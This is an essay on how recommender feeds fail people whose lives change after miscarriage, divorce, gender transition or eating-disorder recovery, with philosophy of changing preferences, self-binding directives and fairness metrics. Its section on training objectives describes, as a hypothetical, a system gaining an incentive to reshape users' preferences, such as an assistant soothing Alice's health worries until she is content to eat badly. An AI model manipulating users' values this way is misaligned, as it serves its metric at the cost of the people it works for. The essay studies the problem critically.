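Researchers have asked people what happened when they opened a feed after events such as a miscarriage or a divorce. Automated accounts can't show this, though they can show how a feed responds to a button. Sometimes the software had no information that the person's life had changed. In other cases the person had reported the change, for instance by blocking someone or editing a profile, and the old material kept appearing. Better predictions might help with changes that have gone unnoticed, but once someone has reported a change, the company mainly has to make sure every part of its service uses the new information.

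### Pregnancy loss

Pregnancy apps send updates on a fixed timeline, so the updates continue after a miscarriage unless the user can stop them. In *Pregnancy apps and online spaces fail to support individuals grieving* (University of Michigan School of Information, 2021), researcher Nazanin Andalibi describes in-depth interviews with American women who had recently lost a pregnancy. One woman found no way to tell her app about the miscarriage, and it kept sending her messages about the size of her baby. Another still got advertisements for maternity clothes.

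Andalibi also examined 166 pregnancy-related apps. Of these, 72% did not account for pregnancy loss, 18% let users report a loss but offered no support, and 10% only linked to outside sources. This count doesn't depend on anyone's memory, but it weights every app equally, however many users it has. By Andalibi's figure, about a quarter of pregnancies in the United States end in loss, so designers can't treat it as a rare exception.

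*Digital geographies of miscarriage*, by the sisters Bagelman and Bagelman (2024), describes what happened when one of them, Carly, miscarried while using Pregnancy+, an app with more than 50 million downloads. For days afterwards, the app showed her a growing foetus. She eventually found a button for reporting a loss on a profile page, where it was the only item without an icon. Even after she deleted the app, she received emails about healthy daily habits. *Pregnancy Apps and the Silencing of Loss*, which draws on the sisters' approach, reports that companies that had bought data from the app went on advertising maternity clothes and pregnancy pillows long after a user had reported a loss.

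Until Carly found the button, the app had no information about her miscarriage. The later advertisements were a failure to act on a change she had stated, probably because her details were still on an advertiser's list. Once a company has sold a customer's details, correcting its own record doesn't correct the copies. But users can't see which company holds which data, and some of the advertisements could have resulted from earlier searches or purchases.

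After her son was stillborn, the journalist Gillian Brockell wrote an open letter to technology companies about the baby advertisements in her feeds. *How to stop pregnancy ads following you after a loss*, a page from the British pregnancy charity Tommy's, quotes her list of likely causes. She had used pregnancy hashtags on Instagram and clicked on a few maternity advertisements, and she guessed that Amazon had passed on her due date. Some platforms let users hide an advertisement, but The Bump's *Grieving Mom Pens Gut-Wrenching Letter to Tech Companies* reports her objection that this isn't foolproof, even when people give the reason that it's "not relevant to me". A company could take that answer to mean that the baby has arrived and the mother no longer needs maternity clothes, and advertise prams instead.

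After a pregnancy loss, people need different information as well as an end to the baby updates. Andalibi and Bowen (2022), in *Internet-Based Information Behavior After Pregnancy Loss*, interviewed nine American women for about 90 minutes each. The women's main concerns were finding information about pregnancy loss and judging whether it was relevant and credible. Most of them had advanced degrees and household incomes of at least $75,000, so people with less education or money may well have found this harder.

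### Former partners

Pinter, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Am I Never Going to Be Free of All This Crap?*, interviewed 19 American Facebook users who had come across upsetting content about a former partner. Ten had seen it in On This Day, a feature that brings back old posts, and six in their main feed. Eleven had seen it in spaces they shared with the former partner, such as groups, event pages and the comments on a mutual friend's photo.

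Facebook's On This Day feature showed one man an old message in which his ex-wife called him the best husband ever. Pinter and colleagues suggest that fixed measures of a good memory, such as positive reactions and many comments, can backfire after a break-up. This is close to an outdated preference, since the reactions date from a time when he was presumably glad to see the post. They also mention a bereaved father, Eric Meyer, whose Facebook Year in Review featured his dead daughter.

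Another man asked why Facebook still showed him memories of a woman he hadn't interacted with online for almost two years. He had also stopped posting pictures of her and tagging her, so the clues were fairly strong. Because he expected Facebook to infer the change from his behaviour, this looks like a failure to detect it.

Facebook had much clearer information about a woman who had blocked her ex-husband, his family and their mutual friends, but it still suggested that she befriend relatives of his new girlfriend. The suggestions seem to have come from stored social ties. Blocking removed her own links to the people she blocked, but not the links among everyone else, which the software could still use to infer whom she might know. Pinter and colleagues call these leftover connections the "social periphery". They cite an earlier finding that 90% of people keep their online connections to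 a former partner's friends and family, so a remaining link is weak evidence that someone wants to hear about the former partner.

Many participants weren't sure what they wanted. Only four used unfriending or blocking, and seven stayed Facebook friends with the former partner. During his interview, the man whose ex-wife had praised him learned that he could block her from On This Day, but he hesitated because some of the memories were good and he liked her aunt and uncle. A system that removed everything involving her as soon as it detected signs of a divorce would also have served him badly.

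Corrections can also cause misunderstandings with other people. One woman untagged herself from her family's photos to avoid seeing pictures of her former boyfriend, and her relatives asked why she was angry with them. Counting clicks, as in the tests of TikTok's "Not Interested" button, would underestimate how much of a burden correction was for her.

### Gender transition

A trans person may want to hide an old name or photo from some people but not others. In *Digital Footprints and Changing Networks During Online Identity Transitions*, Haimson, Brubaker and colleagues analysed written answers from 283 people who had transitioned while using Facebook. The 2014 survey asked what had been difficult, so it can't show how many people found the experience difficult overall. About 44% of respondents wanted to forget the past or were actively managing its traces, 25% did neither, and the rest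 gave answers that were unclear on this point.

Old photos, names and gender labels each came up in about a fifth of the responses. Users had to untag photos one at a time, and one man expected that going through six years of them would bring back painful memories. Another respondent had changed their gender on Facebook to genderqueer, but their mother's page still listed them as her son. Facebook failed to act fully on the stated change because it updated one record but not another that depended on it.

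One woman's case is harder to classify. Facebook suggested her former name as a tag on pictures of her. Its face recognition had matched her face correctly, but to an old account that she had kept open because some people didn't yet know about her transition. Facebook therefore had two current names for one person and no instruction about which to use where.

These cases don't fully fit the definition of preference change. A trans woman may have wanted to live as a woman for years before she edited her profile, so the record is outdated even if her preferences are the same. A shorter recovery time is also not always better. Many respondents delayed changing their names because everyone they knew would have found out at once, and some feared persecution. An instant update across the whole service could have exposed them.

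A feed that adapts quickly can reveal private information in a similar way. Participants in *Unraveling Entangled Feeds* (2026) worried that recommendations visible on screen in a shared or unsafe place would expose their emotional state or mental health problems.

About 8% of Haimson and colleagues' respondents described moving to a new account, and 5% described keeping several, although Facebook's rules allowed only one per person. Starting a new account is like refreshing a TikTok feed, except that the user also loses their friends and has to decide whom to add again. One respondent wished for a "rebirth" of the account that would clear the old posts and tags but keep the friends. Mutual friends could also reveal who owned a separate account.

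### Recovery from an eating disorder

People recovering from an eating disorder often look for recovery content but are still shown content about dieting and weight loss. Loughborough University's *New research shows social media algorithms can both harm and help people* summarises a 2026 study in which researchers interviewed 31 British adults with current or past eating disorders. They had used TikTok and Instagram to find recovery content but described repeated runs of weight-loss videos and beauty posts. Some felt "bombarded" with dieting and fitness advertisements after engaging with material about eating disorders. In *How social media draws vulnerable users back to eating disorder content*, the lead researcher, Saukko, says this happened even when people were actively trying to follow recovery content.

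The software may recommend diet videos to people who follow recovery accounts because many other viewers watch both. It may also fail to distinguish the two subjects. *The complexities and contradictions of online eating disorder content*, a review of 13 qualitative studies of young people, describes users in recovery who criticised Instagram for treating diet content and body positivity as the same thing.

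The participants followed recovery accounts, blocked and unfollowed accounts, and reported unsuitable advertisements, but none of these actions was a direct statement that they were recovering and wanted no more dieting content. Following a recovery account shows an interest in the subject but not a wish to avoid diets. Blocking an account is explicit, but it covers only that account. Whether the platforms failed to notice a change or ignored a stated one therefore depends on how these actions are interpreted.

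Their reports fit the donated TikTok data, in which people with eating disorders received far more dieting videos than others. It is less certain that diet content increases when recovery begins. In *Caught in the Algorithm*, a first-person account published by the Canadian eating disorder organisation NEDIC, the writer recalls that diet advertisements "reached a fever pitch" after she began working with a dietician, but adds that she also noticed them a lot more. Memory alone can't establish whether she was shown more of these advertisements or paid more attention to them. Some of the people Saukko interviewed felt that the posts had contributed to setbacks in their recovery, but she cautions that this isn't evidence of cause.

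### When the feed notices a crisis

A system that detects a crisis quickly can also cause trouble if it then shows little besides content about that crisis. One person interviewed for *What Is Serendipity?* (2025), a study of surprising recommendations, found that Instagram's Explore page had filled with depressing posts within a day or two. The researchers describe this as a fixation that failed to address the person's changing needs. The New York Times' *The breakup loop and why the TikTok algorithm may keep you heartbroken* describes a similar pattern after break-ups, when feeds fill with other people's heartbreak and advice about avoiding an ex. The bioethicist Jodi Halpern told the newspaper that long immersion in such videos can make it harder to recover. This is an expert's opinion, and testing it would require comparing people whose feeds stopped showing these videos at different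 times.

*Kintsugi-Inspired Design* (Randazzo and Ammari, 2025) uses "grief bubble" to mean recommendations that concentrate on the traumatic part of someone's identity. Randazzo and Ammari interviewed 30 American trauma survivors, including Stavros, who had survived an assault and campaigned on Twitter for better policies. At first he thought his angry posts were productive, and the likes, retweets and replies encouraged him to write more. Later he felt drained and came to think that campaigning had crowded out the rest of his identity. He managed to make campaigning a smaller part of his life only after he left Twitter.

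His feed may have reflected what he wanted at first and become outdated as he changed. But while he was still posting angrily, his behaviour gave Twitter little evidence of the change. Other people's reactions also kept him posting, so ranking the posts he saw differently might not have been enough.

Pat, another survivor of assault, was frustrated that recommendations tailored to her interests gave her no way out of what she called her echo chamber. She said she liked to argue and wanted to see things that made her think differently. Predicting her clicks more accurately wouldn't necessarily have given her that.

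### People who found support

Many people in the same studies valued what they found online. Some of the British adults with eating disorders had deliberately built feeds full of mental-health content, and one called the supportive posts "that little boost that everything's ok". Others saved messages or pictures to use in difficult moments. Belgian girls with anorexia, interviewed for *The Association of Social Media Use and Eating Behaviour*, described both recovery accounts and actively avoiding harmful content as part of getting better. In a survey by Beat, 77% of respondents felt that online spaces could be positive for people with eating disorders, though this doesn't show that their own feeds were helpful.

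New communities can be especially useful to people who have changed, because nobody there expects them to be who they were before. Eloise, a survivor of domestic violence whom Randazzo and Ammari interviewed, was tired of friends asking what had happened to the person they knew, and online she didn't have to explain. Eleanor, who had recently divorced and was under pressure to have children, found a group for true-crime podcast fans who didn't want children, and finally felt "accepted and normal".

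It is often unclear how much the recommender system helped, because people can also find groups by searching or through friends. Lars, a survivor of sexual abuse, did get a recommendation for a men's support group on Reddit, but about half the posts were about drugs and few were about trauma. The 92 participants in *Sharing, Support-Seeking, and Managing Safety* (2025), who had lost a pregnancy, searched for relevant content and safe places to discuss their loss, and struggled to manage what algorithms showed them. Some felt uncomfortable even in groups meant for them.

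Haimson (2018), in *Social Media as Social Transition Machinery*, studied gender transition through 240 Tumblr blogs and interviews with 20 trans bloggers. Randazzo and Ammari cite it among studies where people used online communities to renegotiate and strengthen their identities during a major change. A transition blog differs from a Facebook profile full of old photos because the person has chosen to write that history.

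Participants in *Unraveling Entangled Feeds* believed that the same recommendation mechanism brought them both emotional burdens and support, and they wanted more control over emotionally heavy content. If they are right, switching off personalization would remove some of the support along with the burdens.

### How common these problems are

The interviews show that these harms occur, and sometimes how. Anyone can check whether an app has a button for reporting a loss or whether Facebook lets users untag a hundred photos at once. Participants' beliefs about hidden ranking software, which researchers often call "folk theories", are less reliable.

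Interviews can't show how common the harms are, because researchers usually look for people who have experienced them. Pinter and colleagues only interviewed people who had seen something upsetting, and they could have found 19 such participants even if most separated couples never had a problem. Randazzo and Ammari recruited through 70 online groups, mostly about trauma or true crime, so they would have missed survivors who had given up on such groups or never needed them.

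The interviews also include no comparison with people whose lives stayed the same. A happily married man may get absurd friend suggestions too, and the NEDIC account's writer thought that diet advertisements reach women online whether or not they are recovering. To find out whether people whose lives have changed fare worse, researchers could take a random sample of people who had separated in the past year and a similar group who hadn't. For a week, both groups would record every post they would rather not have seen and how much it bothered them.

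The separated people might see more unwanted posts, which would suggest that the software was slower to serve them. Or both groups might see equally many, but the separated people might find them far more painful. They would then be worse off even though the system made no more mistakes about them, and comparing its accuracy for the two groups wouldn't reveal this.

### Leaving a religion or a moral outlook

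None of these studies recruited people because they had left a religion, a political movement or a moral outlook, so they can't show whether people in moral transition have the same problems. But they suggest which problems to look for.

Stored social ties could matter a great deal. A woman who leaves her church may still have hundreds of online friends from the congregation, whose posts and events would keep reaching her. Unfriending them might feel too final, as unfriending a former partner did to some Facebook users after a break-up. She might also have told her sister but not her parents that she left, like trans people who were out only to some of their friends. If her feed then began to show ex-believers' videos, her parents could find out by seeing her screen.

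Stavros comes closest to a change of moral outlook, since he stopped believing that anger was the most effective way to campaign. But he didn't abandon the cause, and his story is mainly about how much of his life the cause should take up. Someone who rejects a cause might have to give up both the material about it and the people who used to reward them for sharing that material.

A study of religious change would need to interview people who had doubts and stayed as well as people who left. Interviewing only those who left could make a feed look more influential than it was, because it would leave out people who saw the same videos and kept their faith. Participants could also download their viewing histories and go through them with the interviewer. The dates would help show whether the videos about leaving came before the first doubts or only after the person started searching for them.

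## Which of a person's preferences should count: earlier, present or later

A woman who loses her faith after months of watching former believers' videos in her feed may be grateful for them, though she might have been horrified at the start to know the outcome. Whether the feed served her well depends on which judgment counts, and no survey or viewing history can settle that. Philosophers have mostly asked how a person should choose for herself when her preferences change. Some of their arguments don't apply to recommender systems or assistants, because these choose on someone else's behalf.

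### What the person wants now

The simplest view is that only a person's present preferences count. On this view, when Joan tells her assistant that she has stopped drinking, it should stop suggesting wine, however many years she enjoyed it. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) quotes the philosopher Richard Brandt, who thought it "strange" to base a decision partly on what one wanted ten years ago. Another philosopher, Richard Hare, had wanted to drive trains as a small boy. He asked whether that wish should count at all if someone offered him the job just as he was starting a doctorate in Greek literature.

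Temptation is a problem for the view that the present preference should always decide. *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2021) gives the example of a man who, at one o'clock, wants to spend five minutes on social media. Once he has logged on, he wants to stay for thirty, and by half past one he wishes he had stopped after five. On this view, it is right for his feed to keep him there at five past one, although he ranks that outcome last both before and afterwards.

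A defender can reply that the man never stopped wanting to leave after five minutes. Pettigrew points out that temptation feels like a struggle, and that there would be no struggle if people simply swapped one preference for another. Something, such as an urge for quick pleasure, keeps them from acting on what they value. This reply answers the objection, but it means a person's present preference may differ from what he is choosing at the moment, and a feed learns mostly from his choices.

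### Counting every time equally

Thomas Nagel argued in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that reasons for acting don't depend on the date. Someone who will need Italian in Rome in six weeks has a reason to start learning it today, even if he doesn't feel like it. If he ignored that reason, he would be treating his future as less real than his present. On this view, a feed should take into account what a user will want next year as well as what she wants tonight.

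But if all times count equally, the past seems to count too. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit recalled that when he was young, he most wanted to be a poet, and that this desire didn't depend on his still having it later. Did he therefore have a reason to write poems in middle age, when he no longer wanted to? If past preferences count equally, Joan's fifteen years of enjoying wine would easily outweigh her first month without it.

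Parfit's condition also suggests a reply. In February, Joan wanted wine with her dinners in June only if she still liked it then. When she stopped liking it, the old wish lapsed, so there was nothing to weigh against the new one. Nearly all the preferences in a recommendation log are probably conditional in this way. People usually want to watch cookery videos next year only if they still enjoy them. Ambitions, promises and ideals can be different, because people often want to stick to them even if their enthusiasm fades.

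Parfit described a young Russian socialist who will one day inherit large estates and means to give the land to the peasants. Fearing that his ideals will fade, he signs a document that only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks her to. In middle age, he asks her to revoke it. Counting his preferences at all times equally would favour whichever ideals he holds for longer, but how long he holds them seems irrelevant. One answer is that ideals rest on judgments about what is right, and people don't have to give weight to judgments they think are mistaken. But this lets the young man and the middle-aged landowner each dismiss the other's view.

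### A weighted sum of selves

Pettigrew's own proposal is to treat a person as a group whose members are her earlier, present and later selves. Each self rates every outcome, and the person chooses by a weighted average:

value of an outcome = w₁ × u₁ + w₂ × u₂ + …

Here u₁ is the first self's rating, w₁ is that self's weight, and the weights add up to 1. If she isn't sure what will happen, she also multiplies each outcome's value by how likely she now thinks that outcome is.

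One of Pettigrew's examples is Aneri, who is choosing between a job in conservation and one in the police. Police work wouldn't suit her now, but it would probably make her value conformity more, and she would then be slightly happier in it than she would be in conservation. Suppose she now rates conservation at 6 and the police at 3, and that as a police officer she would rate the police at 7. With equal weights on her present and future selves, conservation scores 6 and the police 5. The police would score higher only if her future self had more than three quarters of the weight.

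So the result depends on the weights, and Pettigrew finds almost no rule of rationality that determines them. He suggests giving more weight to selves with whom the person shares memories, beliefs or values. Earlier selves can count too. A woman who has given up her dream of being a musician may still give it some weight if she now benefits from sacrifices her younger self made, much as she might consider the wishes of a grandmother who worked to pay for the family's education. But Pettigrew doesn't require equal weights, because they could leave people feeling alienated from their own decisions.

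A critic could say that a theory with such flexible weights can justify almost anything. Pettigrew replies that philosophy can offer considerations and leave people to set the weights themselves. That seems reasonable when Joan is deciding for herself, but much less so if a shop sets the weights and keeps advertising wine to her out of respect for her earlier preferences.

Another problem with the rule is that its answer can change with how finely outcomes are described. In one of Pettigrew's examples, a man is deciding whether to adopt a girl called Sophie. If he describes the outcome only as becoming her parent, adopting scores 2 and not adopting scores 1. If he distinguishes between Sophie turning out to be an introvert and an extrovert, adopting scores 0, because his tastes would shift as he got to know her. Pettigrew's solution is to describe outcomes in enough detail to include everything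 that any of the person's selves will ever care about, but no company has such a description for its users.

### What the person wants to want

Harry Frankfurt, in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), pointed out that people have desires about their own desires. An unwilling addict, for example, wants the drug but also wants not to be moved by that desire. Frankfurt held that the desire the addict endorses on reflection is more truly his own.

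*Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) applies this idea to recommender systems. Brown argues that people are authentic only if they act on desires they endorse and understand what those desires are. Like Kleinberg and colleagues, Brown thinks that clicks and watching time are weak evidence of which desires people endorse. Brown also cites an experiment in which 78% of participants set binding limits on their phone use and kept them until the final weeks. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. This is good evidence that many people want to use their phones less than they do, but it doesn't show that personalization causes the unwanted use.

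Recommendations can also help people understand themselves. Brown describes the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept suggesting lesbian storylines and playlists. If she had seen only what she asked for, she might not have started to question her sexuality. Giving people more control over their feeds could therefore make such discoveries less likely.

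But a feed can also mislead people about themselves. In one of Brown's imaginary cases, Farah, a progressive Muslim, sees many posts aimed at conservative women and concludes that she must be behaving like one, so she cuts down contact with her family. She actually gets the posts because she lives in a Muslim neighbourhood. Brown therefore wants services to explain their recommendations, and suggests they could point out a pattern and ask users whether they want more of the same.

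Pettigrew raises two objections to letting reflection decide. First, reflective desires often change along with ordinary ones. A man may be glad that he doesn't want children, then become a father and be equally glad that he does. Second, it is unclear why reflective desires should always override ordinary ones. Someone ashamed of enjoying reality television could develop a taste for Handel, but he could also stop being ashamed. Frankfurt held that a person can settle such a conflict by identifying wholeheartedly with one desire. That may work for an addict who is certain he wants to stop, but people in the middle of a change often haven't settled on one.

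### Choices whose value is hidden beforehand

For some choices, even careful reflection may not be enough. L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people can't know what being a parent will be like for them until they have a child, and that having one may change what they care about. Their present preferences are formed without this knowledge, and the better-informed preferences will exist only if they have a child.

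Pettigrew replies that people can treat their future values like any other unknown fact and estimate them from the experience of people like themselves. Paul objects that someone who decides this way defers to strangers about her own life. The dispute also applies to collaborative filtering, which makes the same kind of estimate. Brown sides with Pettigrew, provided that people weigh the prediction rather than simply obey it. If Joan were wondering whether to give up alcohol, a feed could show her people who were glad they had stopped and people who weren't. It would be harder to defend a feed that calculated which outcome would make her happier and steered her there.

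Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed a test for nudges, which are attempts to influence a decision without removing any options. A nudge passes if people approve of it once they know how it worked. As Pettigrew explains, Paul and Sunstein later found that a nudge can pass by changing the values people use to judge it. For example, a government might use subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to make a man adopt a child, and he might come to love the child so much that he is glad of the manipulation. For the same reason, the gratitude of the woman who lost her faith can't by itself show that the feed treated her well. Pettigrew has since tried to build a better test from his weighted sum.

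### Learning to value something

The people in Paul's examples choose an experience without knowing what it will be like, but many people change their values slowly and on purpose. In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard describes a student who takes a music class because she wants to love classical music but doesn't yet. She may have to promise herself chocolate to get through a symphony. She can't fully explain why the music is worth the effort until she appreciates it. Callard calls reasons like hers proleptic, meaning they anticipate a value the person has only begun to grasp.

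Some moral transitions fit this account. Suppose Tom suspects he ought to care about farm animals but still loves bacon. The arguments against eating it seem stronger to him than his own feelings. His past and present preferences both favour bacon recipes. Even on reflection he is unsure, because he wonders whether he is just being sentimental. He is trying to change, but a feed that followed any of these preferences would help him little.

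To help someone like Tom, a system would have to offer things he can use at this stage, such as a good vegetarian recipe, a farmer's account of the work or a clear argument on either side. Videos for committed activists might put him off, or persuade him before he understood the case. The system also shouldn't infer from a bacon sandwich on Sunday that he has given up, just as Callard's student doesn't stop aspiring when she dozes off at a concert.

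But people can aspire to terrible things. A young man trying to harden himself to join a violent movement also wants to acquire values he doesn't yet hold, and his viewing history may look much like that of any other eager learner. One reply is that a system should support the learning without pushing people towards the values they aspire to. If a value is worth having, a person should be able to keep it after understanding it better, including its critics' best arguments. Exposure to criticism is therefore useful for both Tom and the young man, though preventing violence would justify stronger measures whatever the young man wanted.

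Callard's account also doesn't cover many people who leave a religion. Some are trying to become more honest or more independent, but others find that they have stopped believing and aren't pursuing any new value. An assistant that treated this second group's doubts as a step toward new values would assume an aim they don't have.

### Asking in advance to be overruled

People with bipolar disorder sometimes ask doctors to follow their earlier wishes rather than their later ones. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a German study, describes a document in which a patient who is well agrees to compulsory admission or treatment in a future crisis. A member of the treatment team also signs it. Unlike an ordinary advance directive, it can't be revoked by the patient in the circumstances for which she wrote it. Dutch law has provided for such documents since 2008, according to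 *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023).

The usual argument for following a patient's earlier wish is that, after several episodes, she knows that in the next one she will refuse treatment, do things she later regrets and perhaps try to kill herself. Her earlier wish counts for more not because it came first but because she made it while she was able to weigh up treatment, an ability the illness will take away for a time.

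But a person in an episode still has wishes, and she is the one doctors will detain. Pettigrew notes that a person loses some autonomy when others remove an option she would have chosen. The earlier self is taking autonomy from the later one if each self has its own, but if autonomy belongs to the whole person, she may be using it to run her own life.

Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, found that 77% of 932 British people diagnosed with the disorder thought self-binding was definitely or probably a good idea. Another 10% thought it wasn't, and nearly all the rest were neutral. Of the 565 who gave usable reasons, 463 were in favour, and 89% of those 463 wrote that illness distorted their thinking. One respondent said "It gives back the power to me" about giving staff permission to detain them.

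Of the 65 opponents who gave reasons, 26 said their thinking could still be valid when they were unwell. "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human," one wrote. Another enjoyed mania and found it productive. About half had practical worries, for instance that they might change their minds while well and forget to update the document, so that doctors would enforce an outdated preference.

The support is striking, but the survey probably overstates it somewhat. Only about one in eighteen people on the charity's mailing list completed a questionnaire. Respondents first read that some people think self-binding is a good idea, and were then asked about respecting a care plan, with no mention of compulsory treatment. Most were presumably well at the time, so their answers mainly reflect what people think when they would sign such a document, not what they think in a crisis. However, many of those who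 gave reasons had relevant experience, as 62% had been in hospital for their mental health and 34% had been compulsorily detained.

AI assistants could receive similar requests. A man with bipolar disorder might tell a shopping assistant to refuse large purchases if he became manic. The case for following that instruction later depends on whether he has lost the capacity to decide. A psychiatrist can examine him for this, but an assistant can only guess from his messages and spending. If it wrongly guessed that he had lost capacity, it would treat an ordinary change of mind as a symptom.

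*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a milder example. Alice tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later asks it to order a burger. Nothing suggests that she has lost the capacity to choose her dinner, so the argument for self-binding directives doesn't apply. The assistant might fairly remind her of what she said, or make her wait ten minutes if she had asked for that. But if she still wants to drop the rule a month later, her earlier self has no obvious right to stop her.

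### Children and the open future

Adults may also overrule a thirteen-year-old, but for a different reason. Joel Feinberg argued in *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980) that children have some rights which adults must hold in trust for them. A small child can't yet choose a career or a religion, but her parents can violate her right to choose them later by closing off the options before she grows up. One of Feinberg's cases was Amish parents who took their children out of school after the eighth grade, leaving them prepared for farm life and little else.

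Feinberg's argument has an advantage over counting all times equally or taking a weighted sum, because those approaches require some idea of what a child will want as an adult, while his requires only that she be able to choose. It limits parents as well as companies. A girl from a strict religious family may have an interest in learning about other ways of life, even if her parents would rather she didn't see them in her feed.

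However, no childhood can keep every option open. A girl who trains as a gymnast for twenty hours a week won't also become a concert violinist, and a feed divided equally among all possible interests would bore her. Her wishes as an adult will also depend partly on how she grew up, so they can't serve as a neutral standard. Feinberg recognised this circularity and answered that children have inclinations of their own from early on and gradually take over shaping themselves, so adults should follow those inclinations as they appear.

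A gymnast's feed could therefore consist mostly of gymnastics, as long as she can easily find other things and her viewing at 13 doesn't decide what she sees at 17. Dieting videos are different, even if she wants them just as much, because an eating disorder could limit her future far more than a passion for gymnastics would.

### Turning the positions into objectives

A developer who trains a system to satisfy its users must choose, knowingly or not, which of their preferences to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives, using a model in which a person's preferences can change and the system can influence them. A small example with two evenings shows how much the choice matters.

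Suppose Joan still likes wine on the first evening but is about to lose her taste for it. If the feed shows her running videos that evening, or if she has no feed at all, the change will be complete by the second evening. If it shows her wine videos, she will go on liking wine. The second evening's videos don't change her any further. While she likes wine, she rates an evening of wine videos at 4 and one of running videos at 1. Once she has lost her taste for wine, she rates them at −6 and 9. These are the total scores of three plans:

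| Whose ratings count | Wine on both evenings | Wine, then running | Running on both evenings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joan's on the first evening | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Joan's on each evening as it comes | 8 | 5 | 10 |
| Joan's at the end | 8 | 5 | 18 |
| Joan's as they would have been without the feed | −2 | 13 | 10 |

(Running followed by wine is never the best plan.)

If her initial preferences count, the feed should show wine on both evenings, which keeps her preferences as they were. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. A short-sighted system that picks the better-rated videos each evening also shows wine both times, because wine is rated higher on the first evening and therefore again on the second, so the system never detects that she was about to change.

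If each evening is judged by the preferences Joan has that evening, running on both evenings is best. According to Carroll and colleagues, recommender systems that plan ahead to maximise total engagement have roughly this objective. It helps Joan here, but it also gives systems an incentive to change people, which was Russell's worry. Pettigrew argues that a similar rule for personal decisions gives too little weight to what people value now.

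Judging by Alice's final preferences also favours running, by a wider margin. Carroll and colleagues liken this to the usual way of training chatbots, in which people rate finished replies. Judging this way gives a system an even stronger incentive to influence its users. Alice's assistant could soothe her worries about her health until she was content to eat badly, and she would end up truly satisfied.

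Using the preferences Joan would have had without the feed produces the oddest plan. The feed shows wine videos on the first evening, because she likes them then, and running videos on the second, because she would have liked them by then if left alone. But the wine videos have kept her fond of wine, so she rates the second evening at only 1. Carroll and colleagues also consider forbidding the system to alter the natural course of her preferences. In this example, that rules out wine videos on the first evening, so the feed shows running videos on both.

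Under Pettigrew's weighted sum, the better plan depends on how much weight each evening's rating gets. On the first evening, Joan rates two evenings of running at 2, and on the second she rates them at 18. If the feed shows wine on both evenings, she rates that plan at 8 each time. Running scores higher if her first-evening rating gets less than 62.5% of the weight.

The most cautious objective accepts a plan only if every set of preferences the person might have would rate it at least as highly as having no system. If having no feed is worth 0 to Joan either way, this rules out wine on both evenings, which she would rate at −12 after losing her taste for it. It doesn't choose between the other plans. When the possible preferences conflict more sharply, doing nothing may be the only plan it accepts. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories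 but would want to see them constantly if he became a believer.

We also can't tell from the numbers which changes are good. If Joan had been drifting towards sports betting instead of running, the table could look the same, and betting would then be the recommendation for both evenings in two of its four rows. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their own examples, and conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be much use. They remain fairly optimistic, because people often help friends through such changes without a theory of whose preferences count.

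The paper's examples are as simple as this one, and they assume the system knows how a person's preferences will develop. People in the model also can't directly say whether or how they want to be influenced. Joan, for example, might be happy for a friend to talk her into drinking again but not for a feed to do it, even if she ended up with the same preferences either way.

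## What fair treatment would require of designers and regulators

Even a designer who has settled whether a person's earlier or later preferences should count must decide how much worse the service may become for steady users in order to serve changing ones better. Suppose a service has 100 users, 90 with steady preferences and 10 whose preferences are changing. Its designers can choose between two systems with these hit rates:

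| System | Steady users | Changing users | Average | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 60% | 30% | 57% | 30 points |
| R | 55% | 45% | 54% | 10 points |

A designer who goes by average accuracy will pick S, while one who wants either the best result for the worst-served group or the smallest gap will pick R.

Moving from S to R takes 5 points from each steady user and gives 15 to each changing user. There are nine steady users for every changing one, so the total loss is three times the total gain. R would have the higher average only if more than a quarter of users were changing, or if a hit for a changing user counted more than three times as much as one for a steady user. Giving it that much weight isn't absurd, because a bad suggestion wastes a few seconds for most people, but a woman who has just miscarried may open her feed and find an advertisement for cots.

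### Levelling down and the limits of prediction

Under the smaller-gap standard, a system can rank higher even if it makes everyone worse off. A third system, T, with hit rates of 40% and 38%, has a gap of only two points, so it ranks above R even though both groups get fewer hits. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection. It doesn't apply to the worst-off standard, which places R above T because R's worst-served group has a hit rate of 45%, compared with 38% for T's.

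But the worst-off standard can require large losses for tiny gains. Under it, a system with a hit rate of 46% for everybody would rank above R, although 90 people would lose nine points each so that ten could gain one. That trade makes sense only if a hit for a changing user is worth more than 81 times as much as a hit for a steady user. Giving changing users' hits a fixed extra weight avoids both extremes and requires the designer to state openly how much more those hits matter.

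Some of the gap may also be impossible to remove. Suppose the best possible predictor would reach 65% for steady users and 45% for changing ones, who are trying many new things. R then already serves changing users as well as any system could, and the gap could be closed only by serving steady users worse. Dividing each hit rate by the best possible one gives S 92% for steady users and 67% for changing ones, and gives R 85% and 100%. R still does better on the worst-off standard, but its worst-served group is now the steady users. However, nobody knows these ceilings for real people, since the entropy bound gives only a minimum.

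### Recovery time and burden of correction

An average hit rate doesn't show whether a system's service recovers after users change their minds. A 30% hit rate over a month could mean that the system found 10% of their choices in the first half and 50% in the second, or that it found 30% throughout.

Steady users have nothing to recover from, so a good comparison for a standard of equal recovery time is a new user with the same tastes. If Joan waits longer than a newcomer would, her history is harming her, and she would be better off opening a new account. In the running-average example, with a weight of 0.05, a newcomer's estimate starts at 0.5 and comes within 0.05 of the true value after 41 choices, while Joan's takes 55. A company can measure this difference without knowing how predictable anyone is.

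A standard for how quickly a system should adapt to changed preferences would have to specify whether to measure the delay in choices or in days. Giving more weight to each of an occasional shopper's purchases would help the system recognize her new tastes in fewer days, but it would also cause more mistakes when she buys presents for other people.

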